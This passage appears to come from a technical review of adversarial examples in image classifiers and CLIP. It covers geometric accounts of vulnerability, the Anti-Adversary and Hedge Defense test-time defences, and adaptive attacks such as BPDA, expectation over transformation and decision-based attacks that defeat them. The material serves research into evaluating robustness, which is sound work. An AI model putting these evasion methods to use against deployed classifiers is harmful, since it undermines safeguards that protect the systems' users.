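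Their experiments suggest that the effect extends further. They trained three-layer networks on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions, using smaller and smaller initial weights in the first layer. This moved the boundary farther away in the perpendicular directions but barely changed its distance within the 32 dimensions. Weight decay should help in the same way. It multiplies ŵᵢ by (1 − ηλ) at each update, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay, and no training image increases the weight again.

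But ordinary image classifiers are usually trained with weight decay and are still easy to attack. The unpadded ResNet-18 in the padding experiment is an example, so leftover initial weights are unlikely to be the main cause of its vulnerability.

### Networks with no training at all

*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proved that a network can have adversarial examples before any training. For a two-layer network with random weights and an input of length √d, where d is the input's dimension, one gradient step of suitable sign and size changes the sign of the output with high probability. The step's length does not grow with d. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, so a step of length 1 would be less than 2% of the input's length.

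In the proof, the output and the length of its gradient are both typically around 1, but the gradient hardly changes until the input has moved a distance comparable to √d. A step of constant length therefore crosses a region where the network is almost linear, which is how Goodfellow and colleagues supposed trained networks behave. For ReLU networks, the theorem requires the number of neurons to be at least about log²(d) times the input dimension, but less than exponential in it. Montanari and Wu (2022) proved a similar one-step result for a wider range of activation functions in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*.

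Bubeck and colleagues also tested random networks. For networks with one hidden layer, more than 50 neurons and more than 50 input dimensions, they found a step that changed the output's sign for each of 10,000 samples. They got the same result with up to six hidden layers at larger sizes.

The network therefore starts with steep directions, which training has to remove and can remove only where the training data vary. The theorem doesn't extend to trained networks, though, because their weights are no longer random in the directions that matter for classification. An untrained network also hasn't learned any correct labels that a perturbation could change.

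### The number of directions that lead off the data

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) emphasise codimension in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*. Codimension is the number of dimensions of the space minus that of the data. To be robust at a budget ε, a classifier must correctly classify every point within distance ε of the data. These points form a tube that has the full dimension of the space, even when the data form only a curve or a surface. Adversarial training, in an idealised form, trains on balls of radius ε around the training images, which cover only part of the tube. For a fixed number of images from a two-dimensional surface, the paper's upper bound on the covered share shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the codimension.

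They tested this on two concentric circles with radii of 1 and 3, and ordinary networks became steadily less robust as the surrounding space gained unused dimensions. In a second test, the classes were two parallel planes a distance of 2 apart, and the networks were adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1. Attacks with smaller budgets still succeeded, and the budget they needed shrank as the codimension grew.

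A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, resisted the attacks on both datasets at every codimension. For the circles, this is because moving an input a distance h perpendicular to their plane adds h² to its squared distance from every training point, so the closest one stays the same. Unused dimensions therefore don't make a classifier vulnerable unless its output has a slope along them.

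Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the direction of FGSM perturbations on the circles. Between 88% and 97% of them lay within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the data. At a codimension of 1, this is far more than the 11% expected of random directions. At a codimension of 500, more than 99.9% of random directions would lie that close to perpendicular, compared with 93% of the perturbations. A nearly perpendicular perturbation in high dimensions is therefore not evidence that the attack is biased towards leaving the data.

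### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir and colleagues turned these ideas into an account of training, which they call the dimpled manifold model. The manifold is the thin, curved set on or near which natural images lie. Early in training, the decision boundary moves close to the whole of this set. Training then pushes the boundary slightly to one side or the other around each group of images, creating shallow dimples that give the images their correct labels. Shallow dimples are enough to fit the labels when the classifier's output changes steeply perpendicular to the set. Because the dimples are shallow, an attacker needs to move an image only a short way to cross the boundary. On this account, adversarial training makes the dimples deeper.

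Some observations fit the model. When Shamir and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell rapidly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated without falling further. They also ran PGD with its steps restricted to the manifold, as estimated by an autoencoder. Compared with unrestricted PGD, this required much longer perturbations, while restricting the steps to the perpendicular directions required perturbations only 1% to 3% longer. The perturbations along the manifold looked more meaningful, for example reshaping a plane's wings to look like a bird's.

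The main weakness is that chance predicts similar numbers. Suppose the manifold has k dimensions in a space of n. A random perturbation is then about √(n/k) times as long as its component along the manifold. By the rule that Fawzi and colleagues tested, an attack restricted to k random dimensions also needs a perturbation about √(n/k) times as long as usual. The table compares this value with the two measured ratios:

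| Dataset | Expected by chance | Perturbation relative to its part along the manifold | Attack along the manifold relative to unrestricted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

CIFAR-10 is the only dataset where the perturbations avoid the manifold more than random ones would, and the difference is small. On MNIST, they lie along it about twice as much as random ones would. Most of the effect therefore comes from the number of perpendicular directions, and the measurements give little support to the claim that slopes are especially steep in those directions. The autoencoders are also rough approximations, and those for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet covered only two classes each.

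### Features that predict the label

The accounts so far treat the steep directions as side effects of training. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue instead in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that training makes networks sensitive to these directions because the directions help to classify natural images.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With labels y of 1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker lowers y·f(x) as far as the budget allows on each image. Suppose f is a weighted sum of pixels, y·f(x) averages 1, and the weights have an ℓ1 norm of 40. The feature is useful, but a budget of 0.05 per pixel lowers the average to 1 − 0.05 × 40 = −1, so the feature points to the wrong class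 on average. Ordinary training does not penalise such a feature, because using the feature lowers the loss as well as using a robust one does.

To test whether perturbations contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. For each training image, they chose a target class, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class, and labelled the result as that class. A picture of a dog might therefore be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unperturbed test images with their true labels.

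With randomly chosen targets, the new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. In a stricter version, the target depended on the true class, so that all dogs, for instance, received the same wrong label. Visible shapes then consistently indicated the wrong class, and a network that relied on them would do worse than guessing. Accuracy was still 43.7%, so the network must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for natural images.

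In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to build images that kept mainly the features this network relied on. Ordinary training on those images produced a classifier with some robustness, which suggests that part of the vulnerability comes from the data. That robustness depends heavily on the perturbation budget. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and measured a robust accuracy of 2.0% at 8/255, against 61.6% for adversarial training. By their measure, the filtered images still contained non-robust features.

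Shamir and colleagues explain the result of training on the mislabelled set without appealing to features. In their two-class version, the first network's boundary passes just below the cats and just above the other class. The attack moves each image through the boundary to an equal distance on the other side. When a second network is trained on the moved images with their new labels, its boundary must lie between the new and the old positions, roughly where the first network's was. The second network therefore classifies the original images correctly. Since both features and dimples can explain this result, the experiment alone is not enough to choose between them.

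### Predictions that separate the accounts

Transfer between networks is one test of whether perturbations exploit leftover initial weights or useful features. Leftover initial weights are random and differ between networks, so a perturbation that exploits them should have little effect on a network trained from different initial weights. Useful features come from the data, so networks trained on the same data should share many of them. Transfer attacks on ordinary networks often succeed, which favours the features explanation. It is less clear what the dimpled manifold model predicts about transfer. Shamir and colleagues list transfer as their main open problem and hope that the common shape of the image set will explain it.

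The padded images could be used for another test, which Bai and colleagues did not run. One could perturb only the added pixels, relabel the images with random target classes and train a second network on them. That network could learn to predict the class from the added pixels, but those pixels are constant in every natural padded image. If these perturbations contain no features of the data, the network's accuracy on natural padded images should be close to 10%.

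Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples have other causes, and cite Nakkiran's method for making ones that contain no useful features. Crawford and colleagues call such examples adversarial bugs and estimate how common they are. For each attacked network, they trained four more with the same design and data but different random starts. They measured how much a perturbation changed the four networks' average output, relative to the typical difference between natural images of the two classes. A value near 1 suggests that the perturbation changed features of the data, and a value near 0 a flaw specific to the attacked network.

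Ordinary PGD images keep their target label under small changes far more often than images made with Nakkiran's method, which prevents transfer to other networks. Crawford and colleagues made both kinds from CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 16/255, then applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes that the network had seen in training. The ordinary PGD images kept their target label 95.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% for the images made with Nakkiran's method, which returned to their true class 85.7% of the time.

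On ordinary networks, a sizeable share of successful PGD images were bugs at small budgets, while most changed features at larger budgets. This is consistent with a network having its own flaws very close to natural images, and shared features that take a somewhat larger perturbation to change. Adversarial training protected against bugs at small budgets and raised the budget needed to change features to about 32/255 on CIFAR-10. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network towards weights around which the loss is flat, protected mainly against bugs.

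These results are the most direct evidence that both kinds of account are partly right, but they depend on the assumption that a perturbation that transfers between networks changes features of the data. Networks with the same design and training images may share slopes in directions where those images do not vary. A perturbation along such a direction would also transfer, and Crawford and colleagues' measure would count it as a change to features.

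## Anti-Adversary and Hedge Defense on CIFAR-10

If small steps can push an image across the decision boundary, further small steps might bring it back. A suitable correction always exists because PGD changes each pixel by at most ε, and reversing those changes restores the natural image, which the classifier labels correctly. Anti-Adversary and Hedge Defense both look for such a correction by following the classifier's gradients just before it classifies the image.

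The defender knows neither the true label nor whether anyone has attacked the image. In *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021) used PGD to attack an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, changing the labels of 2,908 of the 8,492 test images it had classified correctly. They then attacked all 8,492 images again, this time pushing each one away from the label the network now gave it. This returned 1,928 of the mislabelled images to their true class, but it also changed the labels of 2,551 of the 5,584 images that had survived the first attack. A defender who applied the second attack to every image would therefore spoil more images than they repaired.

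No defence can recover the correct label for every perturbed image. If two natural images from different classes lie close enough together, an attacker can turn both into the same image. The defence then receives the same input in both cases and can give only one label, which is wrong for at least one of them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and assume in their analysis that natural images of different classes lie far enough apart to avoid it.

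### The defended classifier and its boundary

Let T(x) be the image that the defence makes from an input x, and let f be the classifier behind it, also called the base network. The defended classifier is the two taken together:

F(x) = f(T(x))

An attacker chooses x, so the boundary that matters is that of F. If Rₖ is the set of images that f assigns to class k, then the region of class k under F is the set of inputs that T maps into Rₖ.

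T can have very different effects, even in one dimension. Suppose f assigns positive numbers to class A and negative numbers to class B. If T adds 0.3 to every input, the boundary of F lies at −0.3, which is farther from the examples of A but closer to those of B. If T instead adds 0.3 to positive inputs and subtracts 0.3 from negative ones, it moves every input away from the boundary of f, but the boundary of F stays at 0, so F is no more robust than f. Resetting the added pixels in the padding experiment is also a defence of this form, and its F ignores those pixels.

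A defence helps only if the boundary of F lies farther from natural images than the boundary of f. Correcting images that PGD computed for f is not enough, because F may mislabel other images within the same budget.

### Anti-Adversary

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, proposed a layer in front of the network that runs the attack in reverse. The layer takes the label ŷ that the network gives the incoming image x, and changes the image to raise the network's confidence in that label. It starts from γ₀ = 0 and repeats

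γₖ₊₁ = γₖ − α · sign(∇L(x + γₖ, ŷ))

The network then classifies x plus the final γ. The update is the same as PGD's, except that it has a minus sign, uses the predicted label instead of the true one, and omits the projection. In the main experiments, Alfarra and colleagues used two steps of size 0.15, so a pixel can change by up to 0.3, or about 76 brightness levels. This is nearly ten times the attacker's budget of 8/255.

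An attack moves an image towards the decision boundary, so the anti-adversary layer moves it away, which is meant to make the attacker's work harder. This does no harm to a natural image that the network classifies correctly. But if an image has already crossed the boundary, the layer makes the network more confident in the wrong label.

The linear classifier of 3s and 7s from the worked example shows this. Its weights have an ℓ1 norm of 39.2, so the layer's two steps of 0.15 move the score 0.3 × 39.2 = 11.76 further from zero. The natural image's margin rises from 2.00 to 13.76, while the margin after three steps of PGD falls from −0.94 to −12.70. No score changes sign, so the defended classifier assigns the same labels as the undefended one and has the same decision boundary.

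Yet the layer appeared to make networks much more robust. It raised the accuracy of the strongest base network that Alfarra and colleagues tested, the adversarially trained AWP, from 60.5% to 79.2% under AutoAttack. Four other adversarially trained networks gained between 18.6 and 20.7 points, and clean accuracy hardly changed.

If the boundary has not moved, the attacks must have missed crossings, probably because the layer makes the boundary hard to find using scores or gradients. For almost any input, a tiny change to x changes none of the signs in γ, so the defended classifier's gradient at x is the base network's gradient at x + γ. That point may be 0.3 away in every pixel, and the gradient there may bear little relation to the gradients near x. The defended margin also jumps at the boundary, from +11.76 to −11.76 in the linear example, and an attack that extrapolates from the slope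 does not account for the jump. In that example, dividing the defended margin of 13.76 by the slope of 39.2 puts the boundary at a budget of 0.35, but it is at 0.051.

Two details in the results of Alfarra and colleagues fit this explanation. FAB, the attack in AutoAttack that depends most on estimating the distance to the boundary, was the least effective, leaving 87.1% of the images correctly classified, compared with 88.3% before any attack. The apparent gain also grew with how far the layer moved the image. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 68.6% with one step of 10/255, 74.5% with one step of 0.15 and 79.2% with two.

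A decision-based attack avoids the problem because it uses only the predicted label, not scores or gradients. The layer almost never changes that label, so the attack should find about the same boundary with or without the layer.

Perturbations computed to fool the base network also fool the defended classifier, because the layer keeps the base network's labels. AutoAttack had already found such perturbations for all but 60.5% of the images, so the defended classifier's true robust accuracy is at most about 60.5%, nearly 19 points below the reported figure.

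Alfarra and colleagues noticed most of this. In a section on adaptive attacks, they write that an attacker who fools the base network also fools the defended one. They infer that the base network's robust accuracy is a lower bound on the defended classifier's. The argument gives an upper bound instead, because it implies that the defended classifier fails on at least as many images.

The anti-adversary paper also includes a theorem about SimBA, a simple attack that tries one direction at a time and keeps the changes that raise the loss. According to the theorem, SimBA needs more queries against the defended classifier, and can never succeed if the layer's steps are at least as large as SimBA's. But the proof adds the layer's perturbation to the image that the attacker carries into the next round. In use, the layer alters only the copy that goes to the network, so the attacker's image doesn't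 include that perturbation. On the linear score, each of the attacker's steps then lowers the defended margin by exactly as much as it would lower the undefended one.

### Hedge Defense

Wu and colleagues wanted a correction that does not depend on the predicted label. Hedge Defense attacks all the classes at once. It starts from a random point within a defensive budget around the incoming image and takes sign steps that raise the summed loss

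S(x) = Σ over all classes c of L(x, c)

After each step, Hedge Defense projects the result back into the defensive budget. Wu and colleagues used twenty steps of 4/255 and a defensive budget of 8/255, the same settings as for their PGD attack. The name refers to hedging in finance, where an investor holds assets that tend to move in opposite directions.

Hedge Defense relies on the true class having a gentler slope than the other classes. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep the true label stable around each training image, but does not do the same for the other labels. Attacking all classes at once should therefore weaken the wrong label first. Wu and colleagues estimated these slopes on a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. The wrong class generally had the steeper slope on images whose predictions the defence had corrected, while the true class generally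 had the steeper slope on images that the defence had caused the network to misclassify.

A second interpretation follows from the loss formula. Up to constants, S measures how far the predicted probabilities are from a uniform distribution, in which every class is equally likely. Raising S therefore makes the prediction more confident, whichever class it favours. Wu and colleagues suggest that this restores the confidence typical of predictions on natural images, since predictions on attacked images are often uncertain.

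### The one-dimensional model

To explain why the defence should work, Wu and colleagues built a model with two classes and a single input x. The correct label is positive when x is above 0 and negative when it is below. Natural examples lie at least ε from 0, so a classifier with its boundary at 0 would be perfectly robust. The learned classifier has a small bias, which shifts its boundary to the right.

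Suppose ε = 1, the learned boundary is at 0.5, and the slope is 1 for the true class and 9 for the wrong class. For positive x, the learned scores are x − 5 for the true (positive) class and −9x for the wrong (negative) class. A natural example at 1.2 has scores of −3.8 and −10.8, so the classifier labels it correctly. The attacker moves it to 0.2, where the scores are −4.8 and −1.8, so the classifier mislabels it.

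In this model, the defence lowers the sum of the two scores, which is −8x − 5 for positive x. This sum falls as x grows, so the defence moves the example right by the full budget, back to 1.2, where the classifier labels it correctly again. For negative x, the sum is 8x − 5, so the defence moves inputs left. Every positive input therefore ends above 0.5 and every negative input below it, which puts the defended classifier's boundary at 0, the correct position.

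The defence finds that point using the sum of the scores, −8|x| − 5, which peaks at 0 because the slopes of both scores change there. The learned classifier's labels change at 0.5, but its scores still contain the correct boundary because Wu and colleagues constructed the classifier by adding a constant to scores that were already correct. The model therefore does not show that a trained network's scores would still contain the correct boundary if the network had failed to learn it.

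The model also uses raw scores, whereas the algorithm uses the cross-entropy loss, and with two classes this reverses the result. The summed loss depends only on the difference between the scores, 10(x − 0.5), and is lowest at the learned boundary, where that difference is zero. The loss is 3.1 at 0.2, and it would rise to 7.0 if the image moved right to 1.2, or to 13.0 if it moved left to −0.8. The defence therefore moves the image left, and it stays on the wrong side, as it would with Anti-Adversary. A random start can put the image on the correct side if it lands above 0.5, but in an image with thousands of pixels, random noise barely changes the margin.

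The premise does not hold here. With two classes, the slope of each class's loss is the slope of the margin multiplied by the other class's probability. When the network mislabels an image, it gives the wrong class the higher probability, so the true class's loss has the steeper slope.

With more classes, the defence can restore a label. The derivative of the summed loss with respect to the score of class k is Cpₖ − 1, where C is the number of classes and pₖ is the probability of class k. Raising the sum therefore tends to raise the scores of classes with above-average probability and lower the others.

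Suppose a three-class classifier gives an attacked image probabilities of 0.49 for the wrong class, 0.44 for the true class and 0.07 for the third. The derivatives of the summed loss with respect to these classes' scores are 0.47, 0.32 and −0.79. If brightening a certain pixel lowers the third class's score at a rate of 1, raises the true class's at 0.5 and lowers the wrong class's at 0.2, the summed loss rises at a rate of 0.86. The defence therefore brightens the pixel, which narrows the wrong class's lead. If the effects on the true and wrong classes are swapped, the summed loss rises at 0.96, so the defence still brightens the pixel, but this widens the wrong class's lead. Whether Hedge Defense corrects an image therefore depends on how the scores vary around it.

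### How far past the boundary attacks go

Wu and colleagues tested Hedge Defense on 25 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks and one ordinary one. They computed each attack on the base network, then added either random noise or the hedge perturbation to the attacked image before classifying it. On the best network, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 66.16% to 72.66%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.1% to 90.6%. The table gives accuracies for that network and for the ordinary one, whose clean accuracy was 94.8%.

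| Attack | Ordinary network | With noise | With Hedge Defense | Best robust network | With noise | With Hedge Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.83% | 74.57% | 74.71% | 71.23% | 75.65% | 79.64% |
| FAB | 0.04% | 84.37% | 84.29% | 66.70% | 78.82% | 82.28% |
| Square Attack | 0.39% | 56.41% | 56.37% | 71.76% | 77.58% | 83.30% |
| PGD with the CW loss | 0% | 15.97% | 15.66% | 67.48% | 71.35% | 78.42% |
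| PGD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 69.16% | 69.34% | 71.43% |

On the ordinary network, random noise restores most of the images that DeepFool pushed across the boundary, but none of those that PGD did. DeepFool and FAB search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so they stop just past the boundary. Square Attack stops as soon as it succeeds, to save queries. PGD continues after the label changes and moves the image far into the wrong class.

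In the linear example, DeepFool would leave a margin of −0.04, because it lengthens its perturbation by 2% at the end. Noise of 0.1 per pixel changes the margin by a standard deviation of 0.14, so it would return the image to the right side of the boundary about 39% of the time. After four steps of PGD, the margin is −1.92, nearly 14 standard deviations from the boundary.

Noise raised accuracy on the DeepFool images to 74.57%. If the boundary were flat, noise would return fewer than half of the images to the correct class, because it is as likely to push an image deeper into the wrong class as out of it. The result suggests that the boundary bends around the adversarial images, as Bell and colleagues also inferred.

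Hedge Defense did no better than noise on the ordinary network. That fits its premise, since ordinary training does not protect the true class. On the adversarially trained networks it usually did better than noise, so the slopes of those networks probably contain some information about the true label.

Hedge Defense also changes which attack is stronger. On the robust network without a defence, PGD with the CW loss lowers accuracy to 67.48%, compared with 69.16% for PGD with cross-entropy. With Hedge Defense, the CW attack is much weaker than the cross-entropy attack, leaving accuracy at 78.42% compared with 71.43%. An attack that works best on the base network may therefore be a poor test of the defended classifier.

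Wu and colleagues also applied a stricter test, counting an image as robust only if the network classified it correctly under all nine of their attacks. By that measure, Hedge Defense raised the best network's accuracy from 66.15% to 68.61%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 6.5. Random noise raised it by less than 0.1 points.

### Attacking the defended classifier

All of these are transfer attacks, because the attacker perturbs the image for f and the defender then classifies it with F. If one succeeded, it would prove that F is vulnerable, but F could still be vulnerable if they all failed, because they find points beyond the boundary of f, and the boundary of F may be just as close in some other direction. An adaptive attack searches for the boundary of F directly.

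AutoAttack is especially misleading in a transfer test because it returns the original image whenever it fails to change the label, as Kulkarni and Weng explain in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024). The defended classifier then only has to classify a natural image, even though there may be a perturbed version close to the boundary that the defence would push across it. Kulkarni and Weng therefore use transfer attacks that always return the highest-loss image they found, as Croce and colleagues did in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022).

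A gradient attack on F faces two technical problems, and Athalye and colleagues published a remedy for each in 2018. One is that T may have no useful derivative because it contains rounding, sign functions or a long loop. The remedy, called backward pass differentiable approximation, is to run T exactly as the defender would but replace it with a simple smooth function when computing the gradient. If T changes the image only slightly, the identity is a natural choice. The attacker then takes the gradient of the loss at T(x) and applies it to x as if the two were the same point.

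The other problem is randomness. If T adds noise or starts from a random point, a perturbation that works for one draw may fail for the next, and a single gradient reflects one draw only. The attacker therefore averages the gradient over n draws,

(1/n) Σ ∇ₓ L(f(Tᵣ(x)), y)

where Tᵣ is the defence with the random choices of draw r. The error from the randomness shrinks as 1/√n. This is expectation over transformation, and it finds perturbations that work for most of the draws.

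For both Anti-Adversary and Hedge Defense, using the identity as the derivative of T gives the exact gradient at almost every input, except where pixels are clipped at black or white. Their steps use only signs, so a tiny change to x normally shifts T(x) by the same amount. The gradient doesn't capture the jump in T(x) where one of the signs flips, so a thorough evaluation of such defences needs transfer and decision-based attacks as well as gradient-based ones.

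Other defences pass the image through many smooth random steps, for which an approximate gradient can be badly wrong. Computing the exact gradient used to be impractical because storing every intermediate image takes too much memory. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes a method whose memory use does not grow with the number of steps, which makes PGD with exact gradients and averaging feasible against these defences.

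Kulkarni and Weng test with nine attacks and count an image as robust only if it is classified correctly under all nine. Three are computed on the defended classifier, including a decision-based attack and one that averages over twenty draws, and six are transferred from the base network. Their defence switches off units in a late layer that matter little to the class the network first predicts, and does not alter the image. A deterministic version raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 56.17% to 59.00%, but its accuracy under the nine attacks was 56.12%, the same as the base network's. As with Anti-Adversary, a transferred perturbation that makes the first prediction wrong also makes the final one wrong, because the choice of units depends on the first prediction.

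### Nine defences tested again

Croce and colleagues applied adaptive attacks to nine defences that perform optimisation for each incoming image. Some, including Anti-Adversary and Hedge Defense, alter the image, and others adjust the network. None of the nine was significantly more robust than its base network, and some were less robust. The defences also made classification slower. Kulkarni and Weng report that Anti-Adversary takes 8 times as long as an ordinary prediction and Hedge Defense takes 46 times as long.

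Kulkarni and Weng call Anti-Adversary the strongest of the nine defences because its robust accuracy did not fall below that of its base network, which implies that Hedge Defense did lower robust accuracy. Hedge Defense can do this because it alters correctly classified inputs as well as mislabelled ones. Wu and colleagues had already seen it turn some correct predictions into wrong ones, though in their transfer tests it corrected more predictions than it made wrong. An attacker who takes the defence into account can search for images that the base network labels correctly but the defended classifier does not.

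Later tests agree that neither defence adds much. These are the changes in robust accuracy that Kulkarni and Weng measured on three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks under their nine attacks:

| Base network | Robust accuracy without defence | Anti-Adversary | Hedge Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAAT | 51.01% | −0.01 | −0.33 |
| DAJAT | 52.45% | 0.00 | +0.10 |
| TRADES-AWP | 56.12% | −0.01 | −0.40 |

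Kulkarni and Weng were promoting a rival method, for which they report gains of 0.9 to 1.8 points on the same networks. But *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) also found that Anti-Adversary slightly lowered accuracy under AutoAttack, instead of raising it by nearly 19 points. The paper asks whether a defence needs to adapt to each image, and proposes a fixed projection of the network's last-layer features, computed once from the training data. This gave small gains, averaging about two points under PGD, with almost no extra computation.

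### The defenders' case

Wu and colleagues tried two attacks tailored to their defence to see whether either could break it. The first added a defensive step after each attack step, which weakened the attack so much that accuracy rose above 80%. The second ran the whole defence at each attack step and applied the gradient at the defence's end point to the input, as in backward pass differentiable approximation. It lowered the defended accuracy of one network from 66.38% to 65.78%, still 2.6 points above the 63.17% that the base network scored under ordinary PGD.

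The second attack was a reasonable test but not a strong one, because it used cross-entropy and a single random draw per step, and left out the other attacks that had proved stronger on the base network. The same base network scored 60.13% under AutoAttack, so the 65.78% figure reflects the strength of PGD more than the limit of what an attacker can do. The first attempt shows only that one badly designed adaptive attack fails.

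They also argue that Hedge Defense does not work by obscuring gradients, and they check for the usual symptoms. One is that a single-step attack does better than a many-step one. They found the opposite on the TRADES network, where accuracy was 68.21% under single-step FGSM and 58.99% under many-step PGD. But they computed both attacks on the base network, whose gradients the defence does not change, so the comparison cannot show whether the defended classifier's gradients are misleading.

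Theoretical support comes from Pal and Vidal, who studied attack and defence as a game in a region where the classifier is linear. If both sides must choose their perturbations at the same time, random noise is an optimal defence. But this result applies to noise that does not depend on the image, whereas Hedge Defense computes its perturbation from the image it receives. An attacker who can run the defence in advance also has an advantage that the game excludes.

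Alfarra and colleagues accept that their layer makes no difference against an attacker with full knowledge, but call this the least realistic setting. They consider attacks that query the model a more practical threat, because companies that sell access to a classifier usually reveal only its predictions. Between two networks that do equally well in the worst case, they would choose the one that better resists such attacks. Their layer raised an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under NES, an attack that estimates gradients from 10,000 queries, from 4.8% to 72.7%.

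The argument is partly convincing, since many real attackers will use standard tools. But a decision-based attack needs even less access than NES, because it uses only the predicted label, not the scores. The layer rarely changes that label, so it offers little protection against such an attack. Alfarra and colleagues tested two decision-based attacks on 100 images in an appendix. The defended network classified 86 images correctly under each attack, while the base network classified 86 under one and 85 under the other. These attacks were too weak to test the defence, given that AutoAttack reduces the base network's accuracy to 60.5%. The protection therefore depends on the attacker using an attack that relies on scores, and anyone who suspects the layer is there can choose another.

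Neither group appears to have published a rebuttal to the 2022 evaluation. Croce and colleagues still regard defences that adapt to each image as promising, and they recommend ways to test them. *Keep It Real* (2025) notes that defences without strong, tailored tests often turn out to be less robust than claimed. Anti-Adversary and Hedge Defense have also become standard baselines for defending CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *Defending CLIP via Noise-Induced Feature Dynamics for Training-Free, Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness* (Brahma and Biswas, 2026) found that they gave CLIP little protection against ten-step PGD, and that a newer method based on counterattacks gave more.

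## Test-time counterattacks for CLIP

Anti-Adversary and Hedge Defense use the classifier's scores to alter an image. The counterattack that protected CLIP better than either of them pushes the image away from where the attack put it, without using the classes.

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for texts, which turn their inputs into vectors called embeddings. OpenAI trained them on 400 million images with accompanying texts, so that an image and its text get similar embeddings. To classify an image x, a user writes one text per class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the class whose text embedding makes the smallest angle with the image embedding f(x). If the text embeddings tⱼ and tₖ have length 1, classes j and k have equal scores when

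f(x)·(tⱼ − tₖ) = 0

This decision boundary is flat in embedding space but usually curved in image space. The list of class names determines where the boundaries lie, so adding "a photo of a wolf" can change the predicted class of some images from dog to wolf without any change to the networks. An attacker who knows the list can run PGD on CLIP as on any other classifier.

### Moving away from the current embedding

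Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, begin by testing how sensitive the incoming image is to noise. They draw random noise n, with each pixel's change between −4/255 and 4/255, and compute the noise ratio

τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖₂ / ‖f(x)‖₂

If τ is at least 0.2, CLIP simply classifies the noisy image x + n. If τ is lower, the defence treats the image as suspicious and takes N steps of PGD to increase

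‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂

while keeping every pixel of δ within 4/255. The steps start from the noise n, because at δ = 0 the distance has its minimum value of zero and the slope gives no direction to follow.

The final perturbation is a weighted average of the starting noise and the perturbations after each step, where step j has a weight proportional to exp(2j). With two steps, the weights are 1.6% for the noise, 11.7% for the first step and 86.7% for the second.

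This objective does not favour the correct class. Xing and colleagues suppose that an attacked image is trapped among misleading embeddings, and that moving it away from them will usually restore its correct label. They took the objective from an earlier attack on CLIP, so the counterattack perturbs a natural image as an attacker would.

In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) measured the damage on a larger CLIP model, averaging over eight datasets. Counterattacking every image reduced clean accuracy from 76.1% to 21.3% and raised accuracy on attacked images from 0.01% to 70.9%. With the threshold, clean accuracy was 61.7% and accuracy on attacked images was 69.7%. The defence therefore depends on how well the noise ratio separates natural images from attacked ones.

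### Are PGD images unusually stable?

Xing and colleagues compared average noise ratios on 100 images from each dataset. Under weak noise, the embeddings of PGD images moved less than those of natural images, an effect they call false stability. Under strong noise, the embeddings of PGD images moved disproportionately far.

Their explanation uses J(x), the matrix of derivatives of the embedding with respect to the pixels. For small noise n, f(x + n) is approximately f(x) + J(x)n, so the embedding moves by about ‖J(x)n‖₂. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, which is a weighted sum of the rows of J(x), so it moves the image along a path that strongly changes the embedding. Random noise has only a tiny component along that path. Xing and colleagues conclude that noise barely moves the embedding of the attacked image x′. A natural image x, they argue, has no direction in which its embedding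 changes unusually strongly, and noise moves its embedding more, so that ‖J(x)n‖₂ > ‖J(x′)n‖₂.

The approximation is accurate for small enough noise. If each pixel's noise is independent and uniform between −ε and ε, the average squared movement is ε²/3 times the sum of the squared entries of J. The conclusion therefore requires that sum to be smaller at x′ than at x.

The rest of the argument does not establish this, because it also applies to the natural image. Random noise has a tiny component along the attack's path there too, and the natural image has strong directions, since PGD's first step from it follows one.

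A linear encoder, f(x) = Ax, is a counterexample. PGD follows the steepest path on it, yet J equals A everywhere, so the same noise moves the embedding equally far before and after the attack. A valid proof would have to show that J shrinks along the path, and this depends on second derivatives, which the approximation leaves out. It would also have to account for changes the attack can make to ‖f(x)‖₂, the denominator of τ.

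False stability is therefore an empirical finding, and later measurements suggest it is rather weak. Malik and colleagues confirm that attacked images move less under weak noise, but only slightly. Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, measured the noise ratio on 20 datasets and found no consistent relation between it and attack strength. On a collection of sketches, the ratio rose between attack budgets of 1/255 and 4/255, then fell at 8/255.

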